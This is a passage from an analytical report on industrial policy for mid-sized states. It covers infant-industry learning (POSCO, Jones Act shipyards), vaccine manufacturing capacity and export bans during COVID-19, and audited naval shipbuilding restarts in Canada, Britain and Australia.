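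This is a less clean experiment than the blockade, because the government chose the industries and may have chosen promising ones. Lane's argument relies partly on timing. Park launched the drive when the United States was reducing its troops in South Korea and the government feared for the country's security. The drive ended after Park's assassination, which was unrelated to how the industries were performing.

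Supporters of such policies most like to cite the Pohang Iron and Steel Company, POSCO. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage*, a newsletter essay, uses its story to argue for national AI models. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to shift its emphasis from iron and steel to machinery. South Korea had almost no iron ore, too few skilled workers and a small home market, and the nearest large market already had Japan's Nippon Steel, the world's most efficient producer. The US Export-Import Bank declined to lend, but South Korea went ahead with Japanese money and technical help.

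By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. In 1985 its costs were below Nippon Steel's and two-thirds below US Steel's. In 1986 POSCO signed a joint venture to modernize a US Steel plant in California. In a 1991 retrospective, the Bank conceded that it had not expected South Korea to succeed in changing its comparative advantage.

A country has a comparative advantage in the goods it gives up least to produce. The World Bank's advice treated that advantage as a given. The argument from *dynamic* comparative advantage is that costs depend partly on what a country has already made, so a government can change them by choosing to produce. The learning curve shows how this could work. Suppose labour per unit falls by 20% with each doubling of experience. A newcomer with a tenth of the leader's experience needs about 2.1 times as much labour per unit. If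 its wages are 20% lower, its labour still costs about 1.7 times as much. It will match the leader once it has roughly half the leader's experience, but it won't get that far if buyers look only at today's price.

This alone does not justify public money. If the newcomer will eventually be cheaper, a patient investor could cover the early losses and keep the later profits. The case for public money depends on benefits that the firm cannot keep. Japan's state-owned Yawata steelworks, which opened in 1901, lost money for its first decade. But Kelly and O'Rourke describe how its engineers took what they had learned to other firms, which helped to build a flourishing national industry.

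POSCO's costs show that the World Bank was wrong about what South Korea could do. The Bank may still have been right about what the country should have done, because nobody knows what the same money and engineers would have achieved in machinery.

### Protected industries that failed

Selection bias is also a problem. POSCO is remembered because it succeeded, while steel mills that lost money for decades and closed get little attention. Natural experiments reduce this bias within a study. Juhász, for example, counts the regions where spinning did not take off as well as those where it did. But economists still choose which industries to study, and industries that died leave fewer records.

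American merchant shipbuilding is a well-documented failure. The United States has barred foreign ships from trade between its own ports since 1817. The Jones Act of 1920 requires ships on those routes to be American built, owned, crewed and flagged, which has given American shipyards a captive market for over a century. Olney's *Cabotage Sabotage?* notes that the United States ranks as having the most restrictive maritime transport industry among the mostly rich countries of the OECD. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that campaigns for free trade, American shipyards have built 0.08% of the world's ships so far this decade, and 16 countries, including Norway and Singapore, outbuilt them between 2020 and 2025. The US Navy has written of a "near-total collapse" in commercial shipbuilding.

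Protection is probably not the only cause of this decline, and without protection some of the remaining yards might have closed sooner. Still, the case shows that protection alone does not produce learning. A yard that sells only to customers who cannot go elsewhere has little reason to cut costs, and with few customers it gets little practice. POSCO's costs, by contrast, ended up below those of the world's best producer.

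Whether China's recent shipbuilding drive succeeded depends on whether it is judged by ships built or by the return on public money. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) found that the drive raised China's share of the world market but earned low returns, left yards idle and pushed down ship prices worldwide. Subsidies for production and investment could be justified if the aim was market share, but subsidies that drew new firms into the industry were wasteful.

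### How far these results apply to a mid-sized state

Most of these studies are about building an industry for the first time. A country restarting one has some advantages over the French cotton spinners, such as retired engineers and old customers, but whatever drove the industry out may still be there. Kelly and O'Rourke point out that much of the research concerns poorer countries catching up with the leaders, whereas Europe's current debate is about rich countries that want to develop technologies nobody has invented yet.

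Juhász has warned against using the cotton study to justify protection today. Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that companies now move technology and people around the world far more easily, so a country may be able to catch up much faster than France did. Juhász also said that infant-industry arguments, which call for sheltering a new industry until it has learned, "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". American steelmakers, for instance, have had plenty of time to acquire know-how. That restriction matters less for middle powers in a field such as AI, where they are plainly behind.

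Barriers to competition are a bigger difficulty. War kept out the French spinners' competitors, and geography protected the Great Lakes yards. A member of the European Union cannot set its own tariffs, so it has to rely on subsidies, as many governments now do for computer chips, or on its own purchases. It can also invite foreign producers in. Margaret Thatcher's government offered Japanese carmakers financial incentives to invest in Britain, and US Steel turned to POSCO, a firm that American lenders had rejected when it was barely established. Both arrangements bring working know-how into the country quickly but leave some control abroad.

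### How long support must last

The successful cases took about a decade or more. The blockade lasted most of the Napoleonic Wars, and tariffs followed. Yawata lost money for ten years. POSCO took about twelve years to go from a rejected loan application to the top of the industry. Britain had cheap iron for several decades before the advantage faded.

The forgetting formula from the factory studies predicts much shorter times. Suppose that a leader produces at a steady rate and loses 4% of its experience each month. A newcomer producing at the same rate would have half the leader's experience after 17 months. With a loss of 1% a month it would take nearly six years, because the leader would have more accumulated experience to match. The real cases took longer than 17 months, probably because a newcomer has to find customers, train workers and wait for suppliers to appear before it can produce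 at the leader's rate.

Gains from support may also fade. *The Dynamics of Comparative Advantage* models a country's strength in each industry as drifting at random but tending to return to a long-run average. In the model, most effects of a targeted change in trade policy disappear within 10 to 20 years. This is hard to reconcile with Hanlon's shipyards. It is closer to the French regions, which kept their spinning mills but eventually lost their wider lead in industry. The model describes the typical industry, while the historical studies cover a few industries in which skilled workers or large plants may have made an early lead unusually durable.

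A government that funds an industry for one electoral term is therefore likely to stop before the benefits of learning appear. Open-ended support also carries risks, as the Jones Act yards show, and Barwick and colleagues found that a shorter period of intervention would have substantially reduced the distortions in Chinese shipbuilding. A reasonable reading is that support should last around ten years, with an end date and a test that the producer cannot pass by selling only to its own government. The test could be winning export orders or bringing costs down towards those of the best foreign firms.

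## An emergency as a test: vaccine manufacturing during COVID-19

Governments often support an industry because the country may one day need it urgently. Histories of cotton mills and shipyards offer little evidence about whether that is a good reason. The COVID-19 pandemic offers more, because many mid-sized states needed vaccines at the same time, and some had kept a vaccine industry while others had let much of theirs disappear.

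The comparison is rough because it covers only a few countries, which also differed in wealth, in how early they ordered vaccines, and in whether they bought alone or through the European Union.

### What a vaccine plant needs

A vaccine plant first makes the active ingredient in bulk, and the method depends on the type of vaccine. AstraZeneca's vaccine, developed at Oxford University, is a viral vector vaccine, which uses a harmless virus to carry a coronavirus gene into the body. Its makers grow that virus in tanks of living cells and purify it. For the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines, enzymes copy a DNA template into messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule with instructions for making a coronavirus protein. The makers purify the mRNA and wrap it in tiny droplets of fat. Either kind then goes into vials on a sterile line, a step called fill and finish.

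Britain's science department told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that vaccine manufacturing needs hundreds of inputs to arrive on time, and that each type of vaccine requires its own equipment and skills. The lines that fill vials are more flexible. In August 2020 the British government reserved one at the drug company Wockhardt in Wrexham, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Wockhardt later used it for AstraZeneca's vaccine.

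A regulator has to license a vaccine plant and approve each vaccine it makes. The Australian Department of Finance lists both approvals among the factors that determine how much Australia pays Moderna under its contract for a plant in Melbourne.

Moderna's plant at Laval, near Montreal, produced its first doses 41 months after the company and the Canadian government announced an agreement in principle in April 2022. Construction took 15 of those months. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, it ran from November 2022 to February 2024, the licence to make the bulk ingredient came in September 2024, and the first doses followed in September 2025. Moderna already had a working process and an approved vaccine, so a company starting from nothing would probably need longer. Part of the final year may have been spent waiting for the autumn vaccination season.

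### Countries with plants they could adapt

Australia had a vaccine maker in CSL, which began as a government laboratory during the First World War. The government sold it in 1993–94, but the company kept making flu vaccine in Melbourne. In September 2020 it agreed to make AstraZeneca's vaccine, and the regulator approved the first doses CSL made in March 2021.

CSL could not make mRNA vaccines. In April 2021, after reports of rare blood clots, the government's advisers recommended Pfizer's mRNA vaccine over AstraZeneca's for people under 50, and Australia had to import it. The Australian National Audit Office's *Securing Supply Through Onshore Vaccine Manufacturing Capability* (2025) quotes an official inquiry's finding that the lack of mRNA manufacturing left the country "reliant on international providers" once problems with AstraZeneca's vaccine appeared. Australia could still make vaccines,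 but not the type its advisers now preferred for much of the population.

Britain had excellent vaccine research but few vaccine factories. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *20 January 2025* (2025) transcript quotes a government slide from April 2020: "We do not have sufficient vaccine manufacturing capacity." The government bought equipment for Oxford Biomedica, an existing manufacturer, and helped it fit out clean rooms. Oxford Biomedica's site later supplied most of the AstraZeneca vaccine that Britain used. Regulators authorized the vaccine in December 2020, eight months after AstraZeneca signed its agreement with Oxford.

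The larger British project was the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre, a new national plant in Oxfordshire. The government gave it £65 million in 2018 and another £140 million in 2020, hoping to finish it early and produce enough vaccine for the whole population. By October 2021 it was still incomplete and over budget. Its managers had planned to make AstraZeneca's vaccine there, and the plant could not make mRNA vaccines, which by then were preferred. They decided not to ask for more money, and the American company Catalent bought the site in April 2022. The Press and Journal reported that Catalent planned to invest £120 million but later delayed the project, and that MPs were told the "mothballing" was a mistake.

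Choosing mRNA would not have guaranteed success either. In July 2020 the British government approved £127 million to buy and convert an animal vaccine plant in Braintree. In February 2021 it directed the plant to make an mRNA vaccine from the German company CureVac. That vaccine did poorly in trials, and the plant made no COVID-19 vaccine during the pandemic. The plant now develops cell and gene therapies, and the government keeps the right to take it over in a health emergency.

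### Countries that had to buy or start late

Canada was a world leader in vaccines in the 1980s, according to a professor quoted in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology's *Domestic Manufacturing Capacity for a COVID-19 Vaccine*. Another witness blamed the decline partly on the sale of Connaught Laboratories to the French company Mérieux in that decade. Imports met about 19% of Canada's demand for vaccines and therapeutic drugs in 1973 and 85% in 2021. Canada still had vaccine plants, including Connaught's old site in Toronto, which now belongs to Sanofi. But the industry minister told the committee that the country had no large, flexible plant suitable for a COVID-19 vaccine.

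The government pressed the big manufacturers to produce in Canada anyway. The companies looked at the available sites in August and September 2020 and decided that capacity was too limited to justify sending capital and experts. They sent their scarce engineers to places that could produce quickly for the whole world. In ordinary times a country can bring in skilled people to restart an industry, as the Newport News shipyard did with British craftsmen, but in a global emergency other countries want the same people.

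Canada's first public project also failed. In May 2020 the National Research Council, a government research body, announced a partnership with CanSino, a Chinese vaccine company, and the government set aside C$44 million to refit a Montreal facility. The council was ready to start trials that summer, but CanSino's vaccine never arrived. The government then spent C$126 million on a new public plant in Montreal. It expected to complete the plant by the end of summer 2021, and the plant would make up to two million doses a month. In September 2025 the health minister described the doses from Moderna's Laval plant as the first "fully made-in-Canada COVID-19 vaccine" (Government of Canada, 2025). This suggests that the Montreal plant had not supplied any by then.

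Medicago, a Quebec company that grew its vaccine in plants, had forecast 80 million doses for 2021 and a billion for 2023. Canada's regulator approved the vaccine in February 2022. A year later, according to a Canadian House of Commons timeline, Medicago's Japanese owner, Mitsubishi Chemical, announced that it was closing the company.

The Dutch health ministry decided in 2010 to stop making vaccines itself, according to GEN's *Dutch Ministry Puts Public Vaccine Production Site Up for Sale*. In 2012 it sold the plant in Bilthoven to the Serum Institute of India, a vaccine manufacturer. Scrip's *Serum's Bilthoven acquisition opens door to cut-price polio vaccine in Europe* (2012) reports that the plant then had over 200 staff and could make more than 20 million doses a year. By 2021 the site was making polio vaccine and could produce over 50 million doses a year, the company told the Science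 Museum Group's *Coronavirus vaccinating the world*. The Netherlands obtained its COVID-19 vaccines through the European Union's joint purchases.

The Dutch sale therefore looks more like a change of owner than a loss of capability. The site has since added a viral vector plant and a filling line, built in 12 months according to Utrecht Science Park's *Bilthoven Biologicals opens Pandemic Preparedness Vaccine Facilities*. The aim is to keep them "ever-warm" by doing work for other manufacturers between pandemics. The Dutch site had staff, suppliers and customers to build on, whereas the Montreal plant needed a vaccine developer to provide a product.

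Japan had kept several vaccine companies, but they mostly made established vaccines for the home market. It began vaccinating in February 2021 with imported Pfizer doses. Takeda agreed in August 2020 to make the American company Novavax's vaccine in Japan, and the regulator approved it in April 2022. The first COVID-19 vaccine developed by a Japanese company was Daiichi Sankyo's mRNA vaccine, approved in August 2023. By then most people in Japan had been vaccinated with foreign vaccines.

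| Producer | Starting point | Decision | First approved doses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSL, Australia (AstraZeneca's vaccine) | Working vaccine plant | September 2020 | March 2021 | 6 months |
| Oxford Biomedica and others, UK (AstraZeneca's vaccine) | Existing plants, new clean rooms | April 2020 | December 2020 | 8 months |
| Takeda, Japan (Novavax's vaccine) | Existing plant, foreign technology | August 2020 | April 2022 | 20 months |
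| Daiichi Sankyo, Japan | Existing company, new technology | 2020 | August 2023 | About 3 years |
| Moderna, Laval, Canada | New plant | April 2022 | September 2025 | 41 months |
| Moderna, Melbourne, Australia | New plant | March 2022 | Expected at the end of 2025 | About 45 months |
| Moderna, Harwell, UK | New plant | December 2022 | Plant opened in September 2025 | 33 months to opening |

The companies in the table worked under different conditions. CSL and Oxford Biomedica worked at the height of the emergency, when regulators reviewed data as they arrived, while Moderna built its plants after the worst had passed. Even an experienced producer can take years to bring a new plant into production. In November 2020 Seqirus, CSL's flu vaccine business, signed a contract to supply Australia from a new Melbourne plant, and it expected to start making pandemic flu vaccine there in January 2026,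 more than five years later.

### The export restrictions of 2021

The strongest argument for a domestic plant is that a foreign government may stop exports. In 2021 several did, and the harm varied enormously.

At the end of January 2021, after AstraZeneca cut deliveries to member states, the European Union began requiring companies to get permission before exporting vaccines. In March, Italy used the rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia, though the EU approved almost every other request. By early April, Australia had received only about 700,000 of the 3.8 million doses it expected from overseas. Australia and the EU disagreed about how much of the shortfall was due to the export rule and how much to AstraZeneca's production problems. CSL's doses, which began arriving at about the same time, made the dispute much less important.

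India's restrictions did far more damage. The Serum Institute had committed to making a billion doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine for low- and middle-income countries, including India. In late March 2021, as infections surged, India halted most exports. By May, COVAX, the international scheme that supplied poorer countries, expected to be about 190 million doses short by the end of June. Deliveries from India to COVAX did not resume until late November.

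Richer buyers faced delays of weeks instead of months. A delayed shipment of five million doses from India contributed to about a month of tight supply in Britain. Canada had received 500,000 of the two million doses it had ordered from the Serum Institute when exports stopped, but it had other suppliers. The United States also kept most early production at home. Until May 2021 Canada's Pfizer doses came from Belgium, although Pfizer had a large plant in neighbouring Michigan.

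Some delays had nothing to do with governments. Officials told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology that Canada's deliveries fell behind in early 2021 because Pfizer was modifying its production lines and Moderna was running late. Both companies expected to deliver the promised doses by the end of March. A domestic factory protects against export bans, but it can also have production delays.

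### Whether buying early mattered more

Canada's experience is the best evidence that a country can do without its own vaccine factories if it orders early. By late summer 2020 it had reserved more than 400 million doses from seven companies, or more than ten per person. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022) found that the government had secured enough doses for everyone, and about 82% of eligible people had received at least two by the end of May 2022.

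Buying this way was wasteful, though perhaps still cheap. The audit estimated that Canada had spent about C$5 billion on 169 million doses, according to CTV News. Doses worth roughly C$1 billion were likely to go to waste, according to CP24's *Most unused COVID-19 vaccines will expire at the end of the year*. By comparison, the government says it has invested more than C$2.5 billion since March 2020 in 43 projects to build up the industry, which produced no doses for the first campaign.

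British evidence supports the same conclusion. *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett's April 2026 summary of the British inquiry's findings, attributes the country's success to decades of research, clinical trial infrastructure, a flexible regulator and a willingness to fund vaccines that might fail. It does not list domestic factories among the causes. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, before any other European country, with Pfizer's imported vaccine. As of February 2022, it had imported 62% of its COVID-19 vaccine supply, and 34.4% came entirely from a British manufacturer.

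But early buying worked partly because so many vaccines succeeded. British officials had put the chance that any one candidate would prove safe and effective at 5 to 10%. At those odds, if the outcomes were independent, a country that ordered seven would have had about a 30 to 52% chance of getting at least one that worked. Canada ordered seven, and its regulator had approved four of them by March 2021. If only one vaccine had worked, every country would have been competing for the same doses, and the country that made them would probably have served itself first.

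A vaccine plant helps in an emergency only if it can make the vaccine that works. Australia's plant could make AstraZeneca's vaccine and Britain's unfinished national centre was designed for it, but neither could have made Pfizer's. It is safest to keep general capacity, such as filling lines, trained staff and a regulator that can judge a new product, because it is useful for almost any vaccine. A country that has this capacity can also more easily persuade a foreign developer to produce there.

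British officials understood this and paid for some of it, including £4.7 million for a network to train people in advanced medicine manufacturing. A separate attempt to get the drug company GSK to make COVID-19 vaccines in Britain failed, according to evidence described in Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025). So a large domestic drug company will not necessarily make what the government needs.

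Hallett also supports domestic manufacturing more than the list of successes suggests, arguing that Britain must be able to make vaccines quickly as well as invent them, and that it must not let the capability of 2020 "wither". A reasonable reading of the evidence is that for a rich mid-sized state, early contracts with several suppliers mattered most in 2021, and a domestic plant was useful insurance. Countries that could not afford to order ten doses per person had much more to gain from making their own.

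### What the new plants are worth when demand falls

The political case for vaccine factories weakened quickly once people had their vaccines. In 2021 the British government set aside £429.5 million to move vaccine production to Britain. In January 2023 the business secretary, Grant Shapps, redirected £168 million of uncommitted money because energy projects had priority. The remaining plan for mRNA depended largely on Moderna, which had agreed a ten-year partnership the month before.

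Canada, Australia and Britain have therefore all chosen Moderna for mRNA manufacturing. The company has the know-how that Canada could not get in 2020. Its Laval plant can make 30 million doses a year, or 100 million in an emergency. The Melbourne plant can make up to 100 million, nearly four for every Australian, according to mRNA Victoria's *Population scale mRNA manufacturing*. Moderna needs customers between pandemics, and new products will help. CTV News' *Moderna’s newest combo vaccine approved by Health Canada* (2026) reports that Canada approved Moderna's flu vaccine and a combined flu and COVID-19 vaccine in November 2026.

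Australia guarantees some of the demand by committing to buy a minimum value of vaccine each year and paying Moderna to maintain the capability. The Australian National Audit Office puts the total cost at A$1.5 to 3 billion, depending partly on how much the government buys. It rated the procurement largely effective but criticized the advice to ministers for lacking a clear analysis of value for money. Fourteen companies had answered an open call for proposals, while Moderna negotiated separately. The Sydney Morning Herald's *How the Morrison Government passed over an Australian company* (2024) quotes sources who said CSL had offered to make the vaccines for much less.

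The most favourable estimate of the plant's value, from a study that Moderna commissioned, is that it could save Australia up to A$4.8 billion over 30 years, as The Australian Financial Review's *Moderna says local plant will produce vaccines by end of year* (2025) reported. That is at most A$160 million a year, including the benefits of avoiding lockdowns in another pandemic. The contract costs roughly A$150 to 300 million a year, but it also pays for vaccines that Australia would otherwise import, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the case for the plant depends heavily on how likely another pandemic is and whether an mRNA vaccine would work against it.

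Seqirus's contract shows what warm capacity costs in an older technology. Australia agreed to pay A$1.007 billion over ten years for flu vaccine, antivenoms and a vaccine against Q fever, a disease people catch from livestock. In return, Seqirus must keep experienced staff, a stock of materials and seed viruses in case of a flu pandemic. It is the only company making these products in Australia, so the government had no competing price to compare with Seqirus's. A 2018 review found that an open competition or a government-run producer would bring the greatest economic benefit, but the health department recommended Seqirus without testing the market.

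Under Moderna's contract, Australia can order any vaccine that Moderna develops against a new pandemic disease, and Moderna can export from the Melbourne plant only if it can still fill Australia's orders. But the two sides would have to agree on the price after the emergency began, and Australia could not use the option if Moderna had no suitable vaccine. The agreement ends in August 2032, and the auditors found that the health department needed to plan better for what comes after it.

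## Audited rebuilding programmes: naval shipbuilding

Warship programmes provide some of the best evidence on what a country pays to restart production after a long gap. A navy buys a few ships at a time and keeps them for decades, so a yard that builds for one government can wait twenty years between classes (groups of ships that share a design). During the wait, people retire and suppliers leave. The programmes also cost enough that parliaments have them audited, and the auditors publish the original budgets and delivery dates alongside the actual ones.

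Naval programmes build too few ships to fit the kind of learning curve that economists fitted to the wartime Liberty ships. But three middle powers have tried to rebuild naval shipbuilding in public view, and all three started with overly optimistic plans.

| Programme | Early plan | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Arctic patrol ships | First ship in May 2018 | First ship in July 2020 |
| Canada, 15 River-class destroyers | C$26 billion, first ship in the mid-2020s | C$84 billion (2022 estimate), first ship in 2032 or 2033 |
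| United Kingdom, first three Astute submarines | £2.4 billion | £1.35 billion more (2009 estimate), first boat 57 months late |
| Australia, nine Hunter-class frigates | More than A$30 billion (2016) | A$45.6 billion (2020), order since cut to six |

### Canada

Canada finished its last Halifax-class frigate in the mid-1990s, and the navy's next large ships did not enter full production until 2015. The government launched its National Shipbuilding Strategy in 2010 in response to boom-and-bust cycles in the industry and several failed attempts to replace ships, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *National Shipbuilding Strategy* (2021). It planned to build more than 50 large vessels over about 30 years. In 2012 it signed long-term agreements with Irving in Halifax for combat ships and Vancouver Shipyards for the rest. Both yards promised to bring their facilities, staff and working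 methods up to international benchmarks.

The government later acknowledged that it and the yards had been too optimistic, given that they were building new classes in "new shipyards by new workforces". The Vancouver yard began with three fisheries research vessels, due in 2017. No one discovered faulty welds until construction was well advanced, and the yard delivered the ships between 26 and 34 months late. The Auditor General of Canada also criticized the planning. Officials thought the yards' schedules were too vague and allowed too little time for tasks, and the government kept amending contracts to postpone delivery as the dates approached.

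The Halifax yard delivered its first Arctic patrol ship more than two years late, but then got faster. Going by the dates in the Government of Canada's *Status report on transformational and major capital projects* (2026), the first three ships each took 57 to 59 months from the start of full production to delivery. The fourth took 50 months, the fifth 39 and the sixth, delivered in August 2025, took 36. This looks like learning by doing, but months are a poor substitute for labour hours because a yard can also save time by hiring more people. The pandemic also slowed the middle ships. Faster construction did not make the programme cheap. The government raised the budget in 2018, partly to add the sixth ship, and again in 2022, citing the pandemic and problems with production efficiency.

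Irving is now building the River-class destroyers, which will replace the navy's frigates and its retired destroyers. The government put the cost of 15 ships at C$26 billion when it chose the yard and at C$60 billion in 2017, according to CTV News' *Estimated cost of warship fleet rises to $84B thanks to delays, inflation*. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who independently analyses programme costs for members of parliament, estimated C$77.3 billion in 2021 and C$84 billion in 2022. Part of the rise is inflation, because these totals count each year's spending in that year's prices and the navy does not expect the last ship until about 2050.

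*The Cost of Canada's Surface Combatants* (Parliamentary Budget Officer, 2021) estimated that a further one-year delay would by itself add C$2.4 billion. The ship's planned weight also rose, from 6,900 tonnes in the budget officer's 2019 estimate to 7,800 tonnes in the 2021 estimate. *Canadian Parliamentary Budget Officer predicts cost increase for Type 26 fleet* (Fabey, 2021) lists this as one of several reasons for the higher projected cost.

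Canada has since simplified the design. The destroyer is based on the British Type 26 frigate, but the original plan combined a Canadian combat management system with parts of Aegis, the American air defence system, and added equipment from several Canadian and European firms. *Canada pivots River-class Destroyer combat system to Aegis and MOTS solutions* (Scott, 2026) describes a move to full Aegis and to equipment that already works with it or with the Type 26. Canada is giving up some home-grown content to reduce cost and the risk of further delay, by avoiding problems that its allies have already solved. Irving laid the first ship's keel in June 2026, so nobody will know for years how much this saved.

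### The United Kingdom

Britain went almost 20 years without designing a new class of nuclear submarine, though it never stopped building submarines entirely. Its yards had built 26 nuclear submarines in the previous three decades, nearly all at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England. The Cold War then ended, and by the time work began on the Astute class, employment at Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, according to RAND's 2011 study of the programme. Building surface ships in the meantime kept some people employed but taught them little about submarines.

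The Ministry of Defence lost skills as well. Its own engineers used to draw up the initial design, choose much of the equipment and watch the builders closely. In the 1990s it decided that private industry could do this more cheaply and cut its team at the yard from about 50 people to four. It gave control of the design to GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine. GEC bought the yard during the bidding, but its design team stayed near London, hundreds of kilometres from the engineers who had worked on the previous class.

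The price was unrealistic from the start. In March 1997 the ministry and GEC agreed on £2.4 billion for three boats and some years of support, less than both GEC's first bid and the ministry's own estimate. They had cut the allowance for unforeseen problems from £451 million to £133 million. They had also assumed that only four of the submarine's 13 major systems would be new, but most of the older equipment was no longer available because suppliers had left the business when orders stopped.

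Three-dimensional design software, which had also been expected to save labour, added to it because the software needed extensive changes before it could handle anything as densely packed as a submarine, and few British designers had experience with it. Construction started with very few drawings complete. The contract paid the company for the amount of pipe and cable it installed, so the yard installed them early and later had to rip some out. By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late.

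In 2003 the ministry brought in Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of its designers and managers joined the project, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest working from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, helped to produce the drawings and taught the yard to fit out hull sections while they stood on end. An Electric Boat employee eventually directed the project at Barrow. British craftsmen had similarly taken shipbuilding skills to Virginia a century earlier. Few countries could get such help with nuclear submarines, because it required the American government's consent.

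By 2009 the estimated cost was 53% above the original contract price. RAND does not divide the overrun among its causes, of which the gap was only one. Britain would probably have overspent even if it had kept every designer, because it signed an unrealistic contract with an inexperienced company. RAND concludes that a country need not always avoid a gap, but should allow for rebuilding in its budget and schedule, which Britain had not done.

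The later boats have been slow to arrive. The sixth, HMS Agamemnon, took 12 years to build, according to DefenseMirror's *U.K. Royal Navy Commissions Sixth Astute-class Nuclear Submarine 'HMS Agamemnon'* (2025), and cost about £1.5 billion, in the middle of the range for the class. The navy formally commissioned it in September 2025, but it first left Barrow for the open sea a year later, according to Naval Today's *UK's newest Astute-class submarine sets sail* (2026). The seventh and last was in the construction hall during a fire in 2024. Officials have still not disclosed how the fire affected it, according to Thomas's *Two years on from 2024 fire, impact on HMS Achilles* (2026). The boat should enter service in 2028 or early 2029, more than 30 years after the first contract.

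### Australia

Australia has built warships in bursts. Its yards delivered the last Anzac-class frigate in 2006 and then three destroyers. By 2012 the country had not built a submarine for more than a decade. In 2014 its Department of Defence asked RAND whether to support a domestic shipbuilding industry or buy from foreign yards.

According to a Parliament of Australia committee's summary, RAND found that Australia paid 30 to 40% more to build a warship at home than comparable foreign yards would charge. This home-build premium ranged from 20 to 45% depending on the type of ship, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Shipbuilding report from RAND released*. The government had left submarines out of the study. Kevin Andrews, then defence minister, said the premium was too high to make good economic sense.

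RAND thought the premium could fall if the yards had steady work and mature designs. Its report *Australia's Naval Shipbuilding Enterprise* (Birkler, Schank and colleagues, 2015) therefore recommended continuous building, in which a yard starts a new ship at regular intervals, whether or not the navy urgently needs it. For large surface warships, it suggested a new start every 18 months to two years. Workers would then take their experience from one ship to the next instead of leaving between classes.

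The Strategist's *Naval deconstruction*, a commentary from an Australian defence think tank, challenged the recommendation with RAND's own figures. Building patrol vessels to bridge the gap before the next frigates would save only about A$89 million across the frigate programme. Most of the expected savings therefore had to come from better shipbuilding practice, which a yard could adopt without continuous orders. It also warned that a yard with guaranteed work is a monopoly whose costs the government would struggle to keep down. This warning fits the record of American merchant yards under the Jones Act.

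The government adopted continuous building anyway, with the Hunter-class frigate as its foundation. The budget for nine ships rose from more than A$30 billion in 2016 to A$45.6 billion in 2020. Strategic Analysis Australia's *The Hunter-class frigate program* points out that, in its 2020 plan, the government said some of the increase was to pay for building the ships more slowly than it first intended, so that the work would be continuous.

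Like Canada, Australia had chosen the Type 26 before any navy had one in service. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found in 2023 that "lack of design maturity" had delayed the programme and was likely to raise its cost, according to Australian Defence Magazine. Officials had also taken 10% off every bidder's price in their advice to ministers without giving a reason. The government later cut the order to six ships. ANAO's *Project Data Summary Sheet* (2025) lists an approved budget of A$26.1 billion, with construction approval for only the first three ships.

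Australia is also paying to keep its old submarines going while it waits for new ones. The Nightly's *Defence blasted for botching Collins-class sub upgrades* reported that in May 2026 the government raised the estimated cost of that work from A$6 billion to A$11 billion over the next decade, even though it had scaled back the upgrades. Auditors blamed slow and inadequate project management. An overrun on an old ship rarely appears in the accounts of the programme meant to replace it, although the two are connected.

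### Slowing down to avoid the next gap

Australia, Canada and Britain have each deliberately slowed a programme to keep a shipyard busy. Australia did this with its frigates. In 2018 Canada extended patrol ship production by 18 months to cover part of the gap before destroyer construction. Britain slowed the Astute programme after deciding in 2010 to postpone replacing its nuclear-armed submarines.

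DefenceTalk's *Royal Navy faces shortage of attack submarines* reports that Britain's National Audit Office found the slowdown had added £200 million to the cost of the programme and delayed each boat by an average of 28 months. The overrun on the first three boats had been £1.35 billion. Leaving inflation aside, the slowdown would pay for itself if it prevented a new overrun about 15% as large. This comparison leaves out the military effect of the delays, as the auditors also expected the navy to be short of submarines for part of the following decade.

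Slow building, a form of warm capacity, preserves some skills better than others. A yard that builds the same submarine for 20 years keeps its welders and electricians in practice, but its designers have little to do. Britain learned this with the Astute, because its ability to design a new class had faded while the Barrow yard was still completing the previous one. RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* considers the same risk for the United States, and the strategies it describes include employing more designers than current work requires. Britain has since designed another class, the Dreadnought, to carry nuclear missiles. *New nuclear sub design review finished ahead of schedule* (Langford, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain completed a preliminary design review for its next attack submarine three months early. Although design reviews are much easier to finish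 on time than submarines, this is an encouraging sign for continuity in design.

### Yards that never stopped

The United States has built warships without a break, so its record helps to separate the effects of a gap in production from the ordinary difficulty of the work. The record is poor. The US Navy's shipbuilding budget nearly doubled over two decades, but the number of ships did not rise, according to *U.S. Navy Shipbuilding Is Consistently Over Budget and Delayed* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

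Spending on the yards themselves has not solved the problem either. WorldPorts' *Navy Shipbuilding Crisis* (2025) reports that the Pentagon spent more than $5.8 billion on shipyard infrastructure and workers over a decade and planned another $12.6 billion up to 2028. GAO's *Shipbuilding and Repair* (2025) found that ships were still often much later and more expensive than expected, and that the Navy had no overall strategy for these investments. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in November 2026 that the Navy's latest plan would need about $54 billion a year.

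Washington has also looked to South Korea, whose yards are among the world's best. The Korean company Hanwha bought a commercial shipyard in Philadelphia in December 2024, and in 2025 South Korea promised $150 billion for American shipbuilding as part of a trade agreement. These deals could bring in know-how as well as money, as Electric Boat brought know-how to Barrow. It is too early to judge the results, because Hanwha has owned the yard for only two years and even Canada's fastest-built patrol ship took three.

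In the American record, warships run late and over budget even in yards that have never closed, especially the first ship of a class. This weakens any claim that the British and Canadian overruns were caused entirely by lost capability. Some of the 57-month delay to the first Astute would probably have happened without a gap in building, so the delay is better read as an upper limit on the time lost to the gap.

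### The case for buying abroad

Auditors compare a programme with its own plan. Parliament can then see whether the government kept its promises, but the result depends on how realistic those promises were. An unrealistically low initial price, like the one for the Astute, makes the later overrun look larger, and a generous budget can hide an inefficient yard. Auditing a home-built ship also does not show what the same ship would have cost from another builder.

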